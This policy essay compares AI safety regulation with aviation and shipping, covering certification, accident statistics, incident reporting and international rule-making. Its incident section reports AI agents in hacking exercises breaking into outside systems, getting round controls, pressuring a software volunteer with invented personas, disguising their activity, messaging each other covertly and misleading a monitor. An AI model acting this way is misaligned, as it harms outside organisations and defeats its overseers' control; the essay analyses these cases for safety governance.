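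The plan's great advantage is that nobody has to predict what millions of customers will do. Evaluators can ask how much damage a capable and malicious user could cause, much as nuclear engineers design a power station to withstand the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this worst-case approach plausible, but they want an open explanation of how the worst cases were chosen. They also want attention to everyday harms, because a small risk may become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale. Amodei's plan leaves wrong drug doses to hospitals and medical regulators, which is sensible if those regulators have enough staff.

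The plan still needs a way to turn test results into decisions. Suppose evaluators let a model attack 50 simulated company networks and it breaks into five. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well real companies defend themselves, how many attackers would use the model, and what those attackers can already do without it. Even if the model breaks into none, its true success rate on similar networks could still be almost 6 percent, and better tools might soon raise it. AI regulators would have to argue about each result because they have no agreed limit like the one aviation has for catastrophic failures.

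Loss of control and automated research are harder still to measure. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a rival proposal from OpenAI, Khan (2026) says that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, and that even cyber and biological abilities lack agreed tests. Khan was not assessing Amodei's plan, but that plan depends on the same measurements.

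Khan also found that OpenAI's version would let a developer release its model if the government evaluator missed a deadline, and that the evaluator could not block a release in any case. The blocking power Amodei proposes would fix the second problem. But a regulator without an accepted test would struggle to justify a refusal, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would probably challenge the refusal.

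Writing the tests into law too early can also lock in the wrong requirements. Amodei says that under Anthropic's own voluntary rules, unimportant requirements can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing. A regulator with the power to revise its tests can fix such problems more easily than a legislature that has to pass a new law each time.

Anthropic's proposed framework would exempt smaller developers, whereas the FAA does not exempt small aircraft manufacturers. The framework would cover a developer only if it passes the compute threshold and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million AI research and development budget would be exempt, however dangerous its model.

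Aviation rules and Anthropic's framework also differ in who has to act first. An aircraft manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner for passenger service until it has shown the regulator that the design complies. Under the framework's main enforcement option, a developer may release a model unless the agency finds a violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. One optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic presents these as choices for lawmakers, who could start with lighter rules and tighten them later.

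In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

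Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that auditors under such a law would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The criticism is fair, particularly since Anthropic had warned of this in its framework in June and suggested licensing evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part of the draft that overrides state laws, and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

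### Approval before release in the United States

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to type certification, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

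The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies released them or used them internally. Aviation has a similar rule for internal use, since a manufacturer needs the regulator's permission even to test-fly a prototype. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, a developer might release several generations of models.

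The US government already controls some releases without such a law. According to LawAI, in June it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

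In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models the framework covers. An aircraft manufacturer can read the airworthiness rules before it starts designing. If AI developers don't know the standard, they cannot build models to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors can see and who can dismiss them. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

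### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification has also failed when the regulator relied too much on the manufacturer. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 by amending the same type certificate. The new version had larger engines further forward on the wing, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

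In the original design, MCAS needed two kinds of measurement to activate and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it could repeatedly move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time, based on a single sensor. Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the design, because certification rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

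On the two flights that killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. The software did what its designers had specified, so better code checking would not have helped. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the crashes as a typical but extreme case of faulty requirements, because nobody had dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

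The FAA might have caught the mistake, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Regulators delegate this work because manufacturers know their aircraft best and employ far more engineers. In 2019, an international review of the certification found that the FAA's staff had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Some knew only about the earlier, weaker version. In 2020, Congress tightened supervision of employees doing delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS.

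AI evaluators could easily end up in the same position. Anthropic's framework would require a new public report on any model that was "materially more capable" than earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. The developer would normally be the first to judge what was material, just as Boeing was the first to judge whether the change to MCAS mattered. An evaluator should therefore get a complete list of changes, including those the developer considers trivial, and be free to test any of them. Developers update their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft, so reviewing the changes would take a lot of staff.

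The crashes also damaged trust between national regulators. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and the EU followed a day later, while the FAA waited until 13 March, after most of the world had acted. Other authorities had relied heavily on the FAA's judgment of American designs, but this time EASA did its own review and let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Canada set extra conditions, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. EASA also said it would examine future American designs more closely.

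EASA could check the FAA's work because it had its own engineers and could demand Boeing's data before letting the aircraft fly in Europe. A foreign government that doubts an American AI evaluation would need similar access to the model. Conner asks whether the unpublished White House framework prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments.

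## Measuring safety from accidents

A type certificate is partly a forecast, because it relies on engineers' calculations of how rarely an airliner will fail. The aircraft's record in service then shows whether those calculations were right. Two crashes showed that they were wrong for the 737 MAX within two years of its entry into service, but for most aircraft the evidence builds up slowly. That evidence is useful only if investigators hear about nearly every accident and there is a reliable count of flights.

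### Two counts of the same year

ICAO publishes worldwide accident figures for airliners each year. So does IATA, the International Air Transport Association, which represents over 370 airlines. Both exclude aircraft under about 5.7 tonnes, yet their results differ a lot.

| | ICAO, 2024 | ICAO, 2025 | IATA, 2024 | IATA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Over 37 million | 38 million | 37.9 million | 38.7 million |
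| Accidents | 95 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Deaths | 296 | 387 | 244 on board | 394 on board |

ICAO and IATA nearly agree on the number of flights, so the gap between their accident figures must come mainly from how they define an accident. ICAO counts any event in which someone on board is seriously injured, even if the aircraft is undamaged, so a passenger who breaks a leg in turbulence can add one to the total. According to ICAO, turbulence accounted for nearly three-quarters of serious injuries in 2024. IATA counts an event without deaths only if the aircraft suffered major structural damage, with repairs costing more than $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower.

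IATA, however, counts four more fatal accidents than ICAO. This is probably in part because ICAO's figures cover scheduled flights, while IATA also includes charters and flights that only move an aircraft to another airport. IATA's death figures leave out 35 people who died on the ground or in other aircraft in 2025, according to its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026).

Inflation can change what a fixed definition counts. IATA has not raised its $1 million threshold since 2005, when a repair that now costs $1 million would have cost about $600,000. Some of today's accidents would not have counted then, so the statistics understate how much safer flying has become. IATA and ICAO also classify causes differently. IATA found no accidents from loss of control in flight in 2025, while ICAO attributes nearly a third of the fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to it.

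### What four fatal accidents can show

Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, and the rate dropped by 60 percent, from 0.27 per million flights to 0.11. ICAO calls the decline a significant achievement, but with so few accidents, chance has a large effect on these figures.

If fatal accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare events vary around their average. Four fatal accidents in a year are then compatible with a true average of about 1.1 to 10.2 a year, using the usual 95 percent interval. Over 38 million flights, that is 0.03 to 0.27 per million flights. The upper end equals the 2024 rate.

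Flying may well have become safer in 2025, but the fall in fatal accidents from ten to four doesn't establish it. If every flight in both years had carried the same risk, the fourteen accidents would still have split at least that unevenly about 18 percent of the time. IATA's count rose from seven to eight over the same period, which is even weaker evidence of a change in risk.

Deaths are an even noisier measure. One crash, of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad, accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths in 2025, according to AeroSafety World's *Mixed Results* (2026). Without it, the total would have been less than half that of 2024.

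A record without fatal accidents can only put an upper limit on the fatal accident rate. If each flight has a probability p of a fatal accident, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n flights without a fatal accident, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

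To show that the fatal accident rate is below 0.11 per million flights, the world's airlines would have to make about 27 million flights without a fatal accident, which takes nearly nine months. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would need 75 years to make that many.

This is why IATA relies on five-year averages. It reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one per 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. The recent figure comes from about 31 accidents in 172 million flights, which gives an interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.26 per million. The earlier rate of 0.29 is outside that interval, which is fairly good evidence of improvement, although the earlier rate is uncertain too. Pooling five years makes sense because most of the aircraft flying in 2025 were also flying in 2021.

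### Casualties at sea

Ships have more accidents to count, but the counts are harder to interpret. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) lists 26,751 casualties and incidents reported by EU member states for the ten years to 2024. There were 2,659 in 2024, 50 fewer than the year before, but chance alone could easily produce a change that small.

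The insurer Allianz counted 2,818 shipping incidents worldwide in its latest annual review, about 16 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to Shipping Telegraph. The EU's count for its member states alone is almost as large. The two counts cover different years, but the main reason is probably that EU states report many smaller events.

Exposure is also less well known at sea. Airlines publish schedules, and IATA takes its flight counts mainly from a company that collects them. For ships, analysts often divide casualties by the number of vessels in the fleet, which treats a ferry that docks twenty times a day like a bulk carrier that docks twice a month. Ships' radio transponders can give a better measure, in hours or miles sailed. But some tankers in the shadow fleet switch theirs off, and a safety regulator most needs to count old, poorly supervised ships like these.

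### Counting AI accidents

AI has neither an agreed definition of an accident nor a public measure of exposure. Its accidents can also be harder to notice than plane crashes. If a general-purpose model leaves an allergy out of a discharge letter and the patient dies a week later, the death may look like any other. Aviation counts hijackings and bombings separately from accidents, which is reasonable because they are rare and passengers seldom cause them. But misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, so statistics that excluded it would miss much of what regulators worry about.

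Developers know how many requests they handle, but a request may be a one-line question or an instruction to work alone for a day. Aviation usually divides accidents by departures instead of hours, because take-off and landing are the riskiest parts of a flight and happen once regardless of its length. Risk may build up differently for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Hours of unsupervised work with internet access could be a better unit than requests, but developers do not generally publish that number.

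Aviation's five-year averages would not work either, because a developer may replace a model within months, and the old version's record is only weak evidence about the new one. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a newly discovered way around its safeguards works on every copy the same day, whereas bad weather in one city doesn't make a crash on another continent more likely. A billion tasks may therefore provide much less evidence than a billion independent trials.

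Even under generous assumptions, a clean record proves little. Suppose a model completes a billion independent tasks without a severe event, and later tasks are no riskier. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit is still an average of about 3,000 severe events in the next trillion tasks. To lower that limit to one, the developer would need about three trillion tasks without a severe event, and would probably retire the model long before reaching that number.

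There is no accident record for the most serious feared harms, such as a pandemic that someone started with a model's help. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the four years since have passed without an AI catastrophe. If each year is treated as one trial with the same risk, this rules out only an annual chance above 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even that overstates what the record shows about current risk, because the models of 2023 could do far less than those of 2026. This doesn't make a catastrophe likely, but people who expect one and people who don't can both cite the same record, so better evidence has to come from tests and near misses.

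### Incident databases and reporting duties

The best-known public collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on press reports and submissions from the public. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, up from 149 in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that scans news articles automatically.

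Researchers can use these collections of AI incidents to find examples of a particular failure. They can't calculate an accident rate from them, because nobody knows how much AI is used overall and journalists never hear of most failures. The rise in reported incidents in 2024 could reflect more harm, more AI use or more reporters covering AI.

Legal duties to report should eventually produce better data. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law covers:

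- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it.

The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish anonymised summaries from January 2027, so there is no official count yet.

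In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. A separate reporting duty for high-risk systems will have little effect until the main rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027.

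Most of these categories require actual harm. If a model broke into a company's computers but hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it in California, and in the EU the duty to report could depend on how serious the breach was. Developers can therefore leave many near misses unreported. The rules also do not require them to report how much a model was in use when the incidents occurred, which a regulator would need to know to calculate a rate.

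### Unauthorised access in 2026

The most informative reports of AI incidents so far have been voluntary. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models had acted against real organisations during hacking exercises.

| Who disclosed it | Date | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
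| OpenAI | 21 July | Models broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | A security alert on 19 July |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Models got into outside systems in three separate incidents | A search of about 141,000 test records |
| UK AISI | 4 August | Models took unauthorised action against real people and organisations | An alert about data leaving a test system |
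| Anthropic | 9 September | A fourth incident had taken place in January | Staff were gathering records for an outside investigator |

In each case the testers had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. AISI had deliberately allowed the models internet access. At Anthropic, they had access only because someone had set up the exercises wrongly, and at OpenAI they got round the controls meant to prevent it.

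Anthropic's count of incidents depended on how thoroughly it searched. Its first search missed the January incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million records, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

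Finding four incidents in 481 million records is reassuring, but it doesn't give an accident rate, because most of the records came from work that gave the model little chance to do anything similar. Automatic searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation.

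UK AISI's *Incident Report* comes closer to giving a real rate, because AISI knows how many times it ran the exercise. It lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. Treating the runs as independent gives 95 percent confidence intervals of about 10 to 36 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.1 to 15 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

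But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A mistake in some prompts also made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means. The figures come from an unusual test and can't be applied to ordinary customers, whose models run with safeguards on.

In the most serious AISI case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents in its own four incidents. AISI saw both from the same model, so the absence of a behavior from a few incidents is weak evidence that a model won't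 engage in it.

OpenAI had an earlier warning. In May, agents in a training run began leaving each other messages on an internal system, although they were supposed to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a team at the company noticed the messages, and some forbidden internet access, late that month. The managers who handled a security problem on the same system in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the system and let the exercises resume. Within days, the agents were communicating again and had reached the internet.

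### Running a failure again

Someone investigating an AI incident who has the same weights and a full record of what happened can restart the model just before it went wrong, change one fact and repeat this hundreds of times. Investigators of the Air India crash cannot fly the aircraft again with one switch in a different position. They have wreckage, flight recorders and simulators, and they were still working on the case in July 2026, thirteen months after the crash.

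AISI used this advantage by rebuilding its exercise as a simulation and running models through it. Mythos 5 had often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and the investigators wanted to know whether this explained its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned this way in the simulation too, and that its justifications were invalid.

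Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief that the targets were simulated therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

Anthropic had used reruns on its own incidents, with results that reading the original records would not have revealed:

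- **Mythos 5** kept attacking when researchers edited the record to make the outside world look more real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Opus 4.7** knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- **An internal research model** had stopped its attack on realising that the target was real. In most reruns it carried on, so the original outcome may have been luck.

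The first two cases look alike to the victim but call for different remedies. Clearer instructions about what is off limits would probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but much less with Mythos 5. An ordinary accident report would have recorded the third case as a safeguard that worked.

Reruns also led Anthropic to correct its explanation of its incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it regretted making such strong claims based on what the models had written. An aviation investigator would recognise the danger of publishing a cause within weeks.

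A model may recognise that a rerun is simulated and act differently, a problem that crash investigations don't have. In Anthropic's replica of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In the real world, they might behave better, or they might mistake it for a simulation as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since testers cannot safely repeat the experiment on real companies.

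The method also requires the exact model, its tools and a complete log. A developer can keep these for models on its own servers, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home may keep no log. Aviation solved a similar problem by requiring airliners to carry flight recorders. A law could likewise require developers to preserve the weights and logs after a serious incident and to let an outside investigator use them.

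### Near misses and confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and hazards in confidence, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

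NASA's role is important because NASA cannot suspend a pilot's licence. A similar body for AI could take reports from engineers and evaluators who might hesitate to tell a regulator or their own managers. Such a body would have been a natural place to send the May warning at OpenAI. Other developers could then have checked whether their own agents were also leaving each other messages.

Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes a second source of warnings. Since 1997, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team has brought US airlines, unions and government agencies together to look for trends before they cause accidents. The airlines agreed not to compete on safety, and the team's analysts study recorder data from routine flights. They might notice, for example, that aircraft are approaching a certain runway too fast.

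Higgins, an aviation professor, wants AI companies to form a similar group, with a button that lets any user report an unsafe answer to both the developer and a shared organisation. The button would be cheap, but its reports would be less useful than a pilot's, because a pilot knows what a normal approach looks like, while a patient who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot may not know it is wrong. Logs of routine use would provide more information, but they would intrude on privacy much more than a record of airspeeds does.

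Drug safety may be a better model for reports from the public, and Ansari draws on it as well as on aviation. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects without knowing how many people took the drug or whether it caused them. Regulators look for unusual clusters of reports and then commission proper studies. Investigators of AI incidents could do the same with user reports and test each cluster by rerunning the model.

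*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI from voluntary safety programmes in aviation and nuclear power. It concludes that such programmes can use companies' expertise to address new risks without overburdening the companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, is the obvious organisation to run one.

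Aviation's data-sharing programmes have two advantages that AI developers mostly lack. A crash frightens every airline's customers, so each airline gains when its rivals are safe. Airlines also share data under a regulator that can ground them if they ignore a known danger. AI developers compete to release models quickly, and a detailed report on how a model got round its controls could help attackers. Developers would probably share most freely within a small group, so outsiders could not judge whether the group was doing enough.

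Aviation's safety system also depends on formal accident investigations. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, their sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Many countries therefore keep their investigators separate from both the regulator and the courts.

IATA found that states had completed only 63 percent of the reports that the Chicago Convention requires for accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share was 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19 percent in Africa. Missing reports also make accident statistics less informative, since IATA has to put accidents without a known cause into a residual category.

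AI companies have begun to invite outsiders to investigate their incidents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's incident together with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Anthropic gave METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, extendable by agreement. This has already been useful, since Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling records for METR. But each company chose its investigator and negotiated the terms, and the next company to have an incident may choose not to invite an investigator.

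A permanent investigator with a legal right of access to weights, logs and staff would remove that choice. It should protect people who report honest mistakes, such as a badly configured test, and leave concealment and crime to the authorities. It could also give victims a place in the inquiry. When an airliner crashes, the states where it was registered and designed have the right to send representatives to the investigation. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into, had no comparable right to see OpenAI's evidence.

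## Getting states to agree on rules that keep up

States let each other's experts into crash investigations as part of a wider bargain. Brazil and Portugal accept each other's certificates, so airlines from both countries can fly between Lisbon and São Paulo. If Portugal let its standards fall below the international minimum, Brazil could stop accepting its certificates, and Portuguese airlines would lose the route. Portugal therefore has a reason to maintain its standards even when ICAO isn't checking.

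Common rules also save a lot of negotiation. ICAO's 193 members form 18,528 pairs, and without a shared minimum standard, every pair with flights between them would have to agree on what counts as a safe aircraft. A cargo ship that calls at twenty countries might likewise need twenty different surveys.

Some rules need almost no enforcement. When two ships meet head-on, both must turn to starboard, and neither captain gains by turning the other way. States need inspections for other rules because breaking them saves money, as when a shipowner skips servicing the fire pumps. States also have a common interest in preventing accidents, since a crash in one country can frighten passengers in another.

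### How ICAO and IMO change their rules

ICAO manages over 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a new one typically takes about two years to go from initial proposal to adoption. The 36-state ICAO Council adopts a new standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. According to *ICAO Amendment Process*, the effective date is four months after the Council session ends, but states may not have to apply the standard until much later.

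Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished in March 2014 with 239 people on board. In November 2015 the ICAO Council adopted a standard requiring airlines to track large aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. The standard did not apply until November 2018.

A state that doesn't intend to follow a new standard has 60 days from its adoption to notify ICAO, which informs the other members. Because states can opt out, a few reluctant ones can't hold up everyone else. But opting out can make it harder for a state's aircraft to fly abroad. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, the shortfall must be recorded on its certificate, and under Article 40 of the Chicago Convention it needs permission from each foreign state it enters.

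Changing the convention itself is much slower, because two-thirds of the members must ratify the change. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Within nine months ICAO's members agreed on Article 3 bis, which bans using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, but it did not come into force until 1998.

IMO used to have the same problem with its technical rules. IMO's *Conventions* explains that governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to take effect. The 1966 set contained fire-safety rules for passenger ships, which governments agreed on after a fire on the cruise ship *Yarmouth Castle* killed 90 people. Governments put all the amendments into the new SOLAS convention of 1974, which came into force in 1980.

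For most technical rules, the 1974 convention introduced "tacit acceptance", which treats a government's silence as agreement. An amendment now counts as accepted on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the member governments, or from governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. A government that objects is not bound by the amendment.

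A rule on weighing containers shows how long the whole process can take. In January 2007, the hull of the container ship *MSC Napoli* failed in the English Channel. Investigators found that about a fifth of the 660 containers they could check were more than three tonnes heavier or lighter than their declared weights. Such errors can make a stack of containers collapse or put too much strain on a hull.

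| Step | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Three governments and several industry groups propose that shippers must verify container weights | September 2012 | 0 |
| An IMO sub-committee agrees on a draft | September 2013 | 12 |
| The Maritime Safety Committee approves it | May 2014 | 20 |
| The committee adopts it | November 2014 | 26 |
| The deadline for objections passes | January 2016 | 40 |
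| The rule comes into force | July 2016 | 46 |

Tacit acceptance shortened only the period after adoption. Governments still needed more than two years to agree on the text, although the danger was well known and nobody's national security was at stake.

### Whether AI gives states the same reasons to cooperate

The bargain between Brazil and Portugal doesn't carry over well to AI. A Brazilian hospital can use an American model over the internet or download a Chinese one, and Brazil has no frontier models that it needs the United States or China to accept in return. Brazil could offer the two countries access to its market in exchange for joining an agreement. But most countries would be in Brazil's position, buying AI from the United States and China, which need them less than airlines need foreign airports.

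The two leading states also see AI capability as a strategic advantage. Portugal loses nothing if Brazil's airliners become safer, but the United States could lose a military or economic lead if it held back a model and China did not. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American AI companies to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

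Suppose the United States and China both promise to delay any model that can find a new class of flaws in banking software. If both keep the promise, their banks get time to fix the flaws. If China secretly uses such a model while the United States waits, American banks are worse off than if there had been no agreement, and vice versa. An airline that breaks the rules eventually has to bring its aircraft to a foreign airport, but a government can use a model inside its own data centres for months without other countries finding out.

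States also disagree about how large the risks are. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies have no consensus on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that many developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse. A plane crash leaves wreckage and deaths, so it is hard to deny that something went wrong. With AI, governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, the UN's scientific panel warned in July (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

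The shared interest in preventing accidents carries over better to AI. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its reactors within months. A disaster involving an American model could similarly turn the public against Chinese models, and vice versa. This gives developers and their governments some reason to care about safety abroad, though a government might also welcome a scandal that discredits a foreign competitor.

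The savings from common technical rules carry over best to AI. A developer would rather take one set of safety tests than twenty, and a small country could rely on results it could not produce itself. An agreed format for incident reports would be like the rule about turning to starboard, since nobody gains much by using a different one. Governments could agree on such things without trusting each other much. They would find it harder to agree on rules that make a developer delay a model or spend heavily on security while its competitors do not.

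### What leaving out military AI would mean

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention excludes aircraft in military, customs and police service. States might not have accepted the convention if it had let foreign officials inspect their bombers. The exclusion does limited damage to the safety of air travel, because paying passengers seldom fly on military aircraft. The article also requires states to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when making rules for military ones.

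An AI model can be in civil and military use at the same time, whereas an aircraft can only switch between the two. The same weights may summarise discharge letters in a hospital and help an army choose targets, so the effect of a military exclusion would depend on how governments worded it.

| What the exclusion covers | What the regime would still cover | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Any model that a military uses | Models with no military customers | Probably most frontier models |
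| Military uses of a model | Public release, foreign sales and civil use of the same model | Military versions, and accidents involving them |
| Models that a government builds for itself | Models from private developers, including those sold to armies | Secret state projects, however dangerous |

Exempting every model that a military uses would defeat the purpose of the rules, because a developer could exempt its best model by selling one copy to a defence ministry. The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption. It covers only AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system that also has civilian users is still regulated for those uses.

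Even a rule that covered only civilian models would have a problem that aviation does not. A foreign evaluator who thoroughly tests a civilian model also learns what the army's version can do and how to defeat its safeguards, whereas Brazil learns almost nothing about Portuguese fighter jets by inspecting a Portuguese airliner. A government might therefore refuse access to the civilian model too. Domestic evaluators could instead run tests that several countries had agreed on and share only the results, but other governments would then have to trust those evaluators.

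The regime would also not cover some of the most serious accidents. If a military model escaped its operators' control or a spy stole its weights, it could harm civilians abroad as much as a civilian model could. A duty modelled on "due regard" could at least require governments to secure the weights of military models and warn other countries of a danger to their civilians. This duty would be hard to enforce, but it would not require inspections of military data centres.

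### Eight months and 46 months

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by having players work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, a result ARC Prize verified.

That took about eight months, whereas the IMO's container rule took 46 months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, an AI rule proposed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have come into force in September 2026. It would have addressed the dangers of a chatbot that could barely use other software, even though AI agents had broken into Hugging Face shortly before it took effect.

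Talks on autonomous weapons have been slower still. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. These talks work by consensus, so one determined state can hold them up, whereas blocking a SOLAS amendment takes a large group. They also concern weapons, on which states are least willing to compromise. An agreement on civilian AI could probably move faster, especially if members could outvote a few objectors.

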